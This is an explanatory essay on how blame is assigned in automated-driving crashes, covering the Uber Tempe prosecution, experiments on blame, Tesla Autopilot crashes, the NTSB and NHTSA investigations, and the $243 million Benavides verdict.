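On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence that does not require a death, so no jury decided the case. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

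NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* gives both sides' arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer, Morrison, replied that Uber had put Vasquez in the car without a second employee, so a crash was "not a question of if but when". He asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

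Brady's description of the job is too simple even if the lawyers are wrong about Slack, because the operator also had to record events on the tablet. But Vasquez was not recording events before this crash, so that duty does not explain why she was looking down. Morrison's "when" is also too strong, because nobody has shown that removing the second person made a fatal crash certain, only that it made one more likely.

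BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* reported that the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, called the sentence appropriate given the "mitigating and aggravating factors". She did not say in that statement what they were.

The court left the offence undesignated, so under Arizona law a judge could later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour. It would become a misdemeanour only if Vasquez completed her sentence, according to MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023). A full term would have ended in July 2026, but it is unclear whether her sentence ended then and how the court finally classed the offence.

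### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Vasquez clearly took blame, and she took all of the criminal blame. Whether she fits Elish's definition depends on how limited her control was.

The operator had no control over the software, the braking limits or the staffing, but she could steer or brake at any moment. According to the car's records, about 19 minutes before the crash the ADS alerted her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, reported the event on the tablet and switched the system back on. In the crash on Mill Avenue, however, the alert came far too late for her to respond.

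The operator could not have known that the software was discarding Herzberg's tracking history. But Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including on the system's limitations, and she knew from the job that people jaywalked. That was enough for her to know she had to watch for them, even without understanding the software.

Vasquez's position was quite different from that of the operators at Three Mile Island, who were looking at instruments that misled them. She could have got the information she needed by looking through the windscreen, which the NTSB estimated would have left her 2 to 4 seconds to act.

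The best argument that Vasquez had limited control is that people struggle to stay attentive for a whole shift. Houck quotes Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, who says that telling people a vehicle drives itself, while expecting them to react instantly to some failures, is "a recipe for tragic loss events". Koopman was discussing cars whose drivers may stop watching until the car prompts them to take over. Vasquez's job was to watch all the time, so his criticism applies to her only in part. It applies much more to the managers who designed a job that people predictably do badly.

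Vasquez therefore seems to have deserved some blame but received a disproportionate share of it. If several people contribute to a death and the law punishes only one of them, that person's sentence may be fair for what she did even though the overall result is unfair. Three years of probation is not an extreme penalty for ignoring the road in an experimental car. The imbalance is that no manager was charged for leaving her alone in it, and that the public has never been told why Uber was not charged.

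One part of Elish's theory fits Tempe badly, because blaming the operator did little to protect the reputation of Uber's technology. Arizona suspended the company's tests, the NTSB described the software's failures in detail, and other companies slowed their plans. Elish was also writing mainly about public perceptions of blame, not criminal law, although she expected those perceptions to influence the law.

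Her account of the media fits better. Kratter and Morrison list fourteen news stories about *The Voice*, most from the days after the police report came out. Defence lawyers chose the stories, so they aren't a fair sample of the coverage, but they show how widely the press reported one detail about the operator.

### Experiments on blame

Prosecutors and journalists might have unusual reasons to single out an operator, so it helps to know whom people blame when they have no stake in the case. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, presented participants with hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine.

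When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. In Tempe, both made mistakes, because the ADS failed to predict Herzberg's path and Vasquez failed to step in. The first result is a problem for any strong version of Elish's claim, since participants blamed the machine when the human had done nothing wrong.

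Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked people to divide responsibility among the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer. Participants mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This separation of blame from control is closer to what Elish describes. It also suggests that explaining automation complacency to a jury might help a defendant less than the defence would hope.

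By contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that participants blamed an automated car more than a human driver who made a mistake in the same situation. But in that study the human and the machine did not share the controls. People may blame a machine heavily when it drives alone, but blame it less when there is also a human in the car to blame.

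All three experiments used invented cases, and participants read a short description without the detail that a real jury would hear. The Tempe grand jurors heard more and were apparently less sure than the participants. Their questions fill half of the fifty-page transcript, and Vasquez's lawyers say the jurors indicted her "only by the slimmest of margins".

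## Tesla Autopilot crashes: driver inattention and system design

Uber's operator was an employee trained by the company, who was paid to watch the road and could be fired for not doing so. A Tesla driver using Autopilot has a similar job but is a customer. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. According to NTSB's *Automated Vehicles*, such systems have considerable limitations, and makers design them on the assumption that the driver stays engaged.

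Tesla decides which roads Autopilot will work on, how the car checks that the driver is attentive, what happens when the driver ignores a warning, and how Autopilot is advertised, though it can't give every buyer three weeks of training or put a second person in the car. For years the main check was a sensor that measured force on the steering wheel. Drivers could pass this check with a hand on the wheel wherever they were looking, and AgriNews (2023) reported that some found the sensor easy to fool.

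Tesla argues that it clearly tells drivers what they must do. Owners must turn on Autosteer in a menu while parked before they can use it. Each time they engage it, the car displays a message telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, and the manual has several pages of warnings. The dispute is over whether instructions are enough when automation complacency, which the NTSB also found in Tempe, makes people predictably bad at following them.

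### Williston and Mountain View

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Model S was heading east on a highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, killing Brown. Neither Brown nor the car braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

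NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance. Goldin reported in *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* that the design let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. Tesla meant Autosteer for roads without cross traffic, but the car let Brown use it on a road where trucks could turn across his lane.

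The Mountain View crash happened in California on 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg's death. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving a Model X on Highway 101 towards a point where an exit lane split off to the left. A paved wedge called a gore area lay between the diverging lanes, with a concrete barrier at its far end. Autopilot steered the car into the wedge. There was no longer a car in front, so the cruise control accelerated the car towards the 75 mph Huang had set, and it hit the barrier at about 71 mph. Huang did not brake or steer away, and a game was running on his phone.

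Tesla said publicly that the crash could have happened only if Huang was "not paying attention to the road". That is probably true, since an attentive driver could have steered back. Days earlier, Huang had corrected a similar movement by the car towards the same spot, and he had told relatives that this had happened there several times, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. His use of the phone is harder to excuse because he knew about the danger, but this history also means that the steering error was a recurring one.

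This time the NTSB listed the automation first in its probable cause. It found that Autopilot had steered the car into the gore area "due to system limitations" and that Huang had not responded because of distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reported that Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" was a contributing factor. Another was the cushion in front of the barrier, which had been wrecked in an earlier crash. The highway patrol had not reported the damage and the state had not repaired it, which made Huang's injuries worse.

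In a third case, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Hawkins's *Tesla’s Autopilot lulled driver into a state of ‘inattention’* reported that the NTSB included both Autopilot's design and the driver's inattention in the probable cause. The three statements seem inconsistent with the one for Tempe, where the NTSB named only the operator as the probable cause although Uber's software had also failed. No obvious principle explains the difference, which is another reason not to treat the order of the NTSB's list as a measure of blame.

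### Recommendation H-17-42

In September 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to develop ways to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert drivers who were not engaged (recommendation H-17-42). A camera aimed at the driver's face measures attention more directly than a steering sensor does, but a person can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

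The other five companies replied, but Tesla had not formally done so by February 2020, when the NTSB met to decide the cause of the Mountain View crash. Board members complained about this at the meeting and repeated the recommendation, which the NTSB has no power to enforce. A companion recommendation asked carmakers to stop these systems from working on unsuitable roads. Tesla held that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them.

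That argument is consistent. It leaves the driver responsible for nearly everything and depends on drivers understanding the system's limits well enough to make the decision. In 2021, Tesla began using the cabin camera to check on drivers, a step toward what the NTSB had asked for.

### NHTSA's two investigations

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can order a recall. It opened an inquiry into Autopilot on 28 June 2016, about seven weeks after Brown's death, and closed it in January 2017 without seeking a recall. NHTSA found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the automatic emergency braking, and no case in which either failed to work as designed. The braking system of that period was not designed to respond to a truck crossing the car's path.

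This is close to Elish's point about certified autopilots in aviation. NHTSA did criticise how Tesla marketed Autopilot, but an inquiry that mainly checks whether the machine worked as its designers intended will tend to miss problems with what they intended.

NHTSA started again in 2021, after several Teslas had run into emergency vehicles at the roadside. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and this time it examined whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising it. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, either because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

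| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

In the third group of crashes, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

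The best evidence on attention comes from the first group. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Only eight drivers had less than two seconds. Yet in 82 percent of the crashes with usable records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had been passing Tesla's checks on their engagement (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024), so the car was treating them as attentive when they were not.

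NHTSA also tested other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but it monitored the driver only weakly. It also resisted manual steering. In the other cars, lane-keeping paused when the driver nudged the wheel and then resumed, but in a Tesla the same nudge turned Autosteer off, which discouraged drivers from helping to steer. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" was a problem because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, while other makers use words like "assist".

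These findings support the claim that Autopilot's design let inattentive drivers stay inattentive. They are weaker evidence that driving with Autopilot causes more crashes than ordinary driving, because NHTSA selected crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and people in ordinary cars also hit things they could have seen. Determining whether Autopilot makes such crashes more common would require knowing how often similar drivers have them on similar roads without it.

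On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars in the United States. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but wrote in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". This wording still attributes the error to the driver. But under recall law, a car can be defective if its maker fails to guard against misuse it could foresee, and NHTSA used the phrase "foreseeable misuse" in its conclusion. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role.

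The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter controls. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened another inquiry, RQ24-009, into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving updated cars. Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When NHTSA tested cars with the cabin camera covered, the warnings began the same way before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

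Twenty crashes among two million cars don't by themselves show that the update failed, since no one expected it to prevent every crash. The camera test is more worrying because it suggests that a driver could return to the old system by covering the lens. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or almost 99 percent, by January 2026. That figure doesn't measure whether drivers now pay attention. NHTSA has published no conclusion to RQ24-009, which still appears to be open.

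### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's main statistical defence is that its cars crash less often with Autopilot on. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported about one crash per 6.4 million miles with Autopilot and about one per million miles without it. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so drivers who grab the wheel at the last moment don't distort the figures much.

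A much bigger problem is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets whoever is driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars crash once per 4 million miles on highways and once per 500,000 miles on city streets, with or without Autopilot. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles and 30 percent of other miles are on highways, cars on Autopilot will crash about once per 3 million miles and the others about once per 680,000. Autopilot will look more than four times as safe even though it has no effect on crashes.

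The figures also leave out many crashes. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to report anything. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes, including severe ones, that were missing from the data Tesla received from its cars.

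Tesla's figures can show that serious crashes on Autopilot are rare per mile. Tesla would have to compare similar drivers on the same kinds of road in similar conditions to show that Autopilot prevents crashes. Even a good result would not settle the argument about design, because a system that prevents crashes on average could prevent more of them if it detected when the driver was looking at a phone.

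### The Gardena prosecution

In December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two felony counts of vehicular manslaughter. This was apparently the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold partial automation system. At a hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had sensed a hand on the wheel, but its data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash.

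Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation, a year less than Vasquez received in Tempe. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. As in Tempe, because of the plea, no jury heard the evidence about how the system's design might have affected the driver's attention.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury did hear that evidence in a similar case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly injured. He and her family's representative sued Tesla.

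Much of the evidence counted against McGee. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit, and about 66 seconds before the crash a message on the display had warned him that the cruise control would not brake. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at 62 mph, and said he had known it was his job to stop at signs. Both sides accepted these facts before the trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

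The same order contains the case against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could use it on an undivided two-lane road where pedestrians often walked. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

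The strikeouts are the most significant of these facts because they show that McGee repeatedly ignored warnings, and that Tesla's system recorded him doing it but kept letting him use Autopilot again. Uber's managers could claim not to have known about their operators' inattention, because they rarely checked the videos.

The evidence on marketing is less clear. Tesla had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, but nothing showed that McGee had seen it. He said Elon Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car, but he also said he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

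In a statement that WYSU (2025) published, Tesla blamed the crash on "a distracted driver" and said it had nothing to do with Autopilot. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot too. But a driver who trusts the car to steer is probably more willing to reach for a dropped phone at 62 mph.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, as Fintool reported. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla (2025) asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the "sole cause" of the injuries. She refused in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's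 *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed, and business groups backed it that July in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for lacking three features that were not standard in 2019: a limit on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Such braking would have brought its own risks, since a car that brakes for things beside the road will sometimes brake when there is no hazard and get hit from behind. They also warn that companies will leave out safety technology if adding some of it makes them liable for not adding more.

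The point about braking is reasonable, but the groups' argument about the other two features is weaker. Although those features were rare, Cadillac had been selling a system called Super Cruise since 2017 that watched the driver's face and worked only on mapped highways. Nineteen months before this crash, the NTSB had also asked Tesla to monitor drivers better and to limit where Autopilot worked.

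Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida's attorney general also supports Tesla. If the court doesn't throw out the verdict, the attorney general wants it to cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The cap would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla has argued that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.
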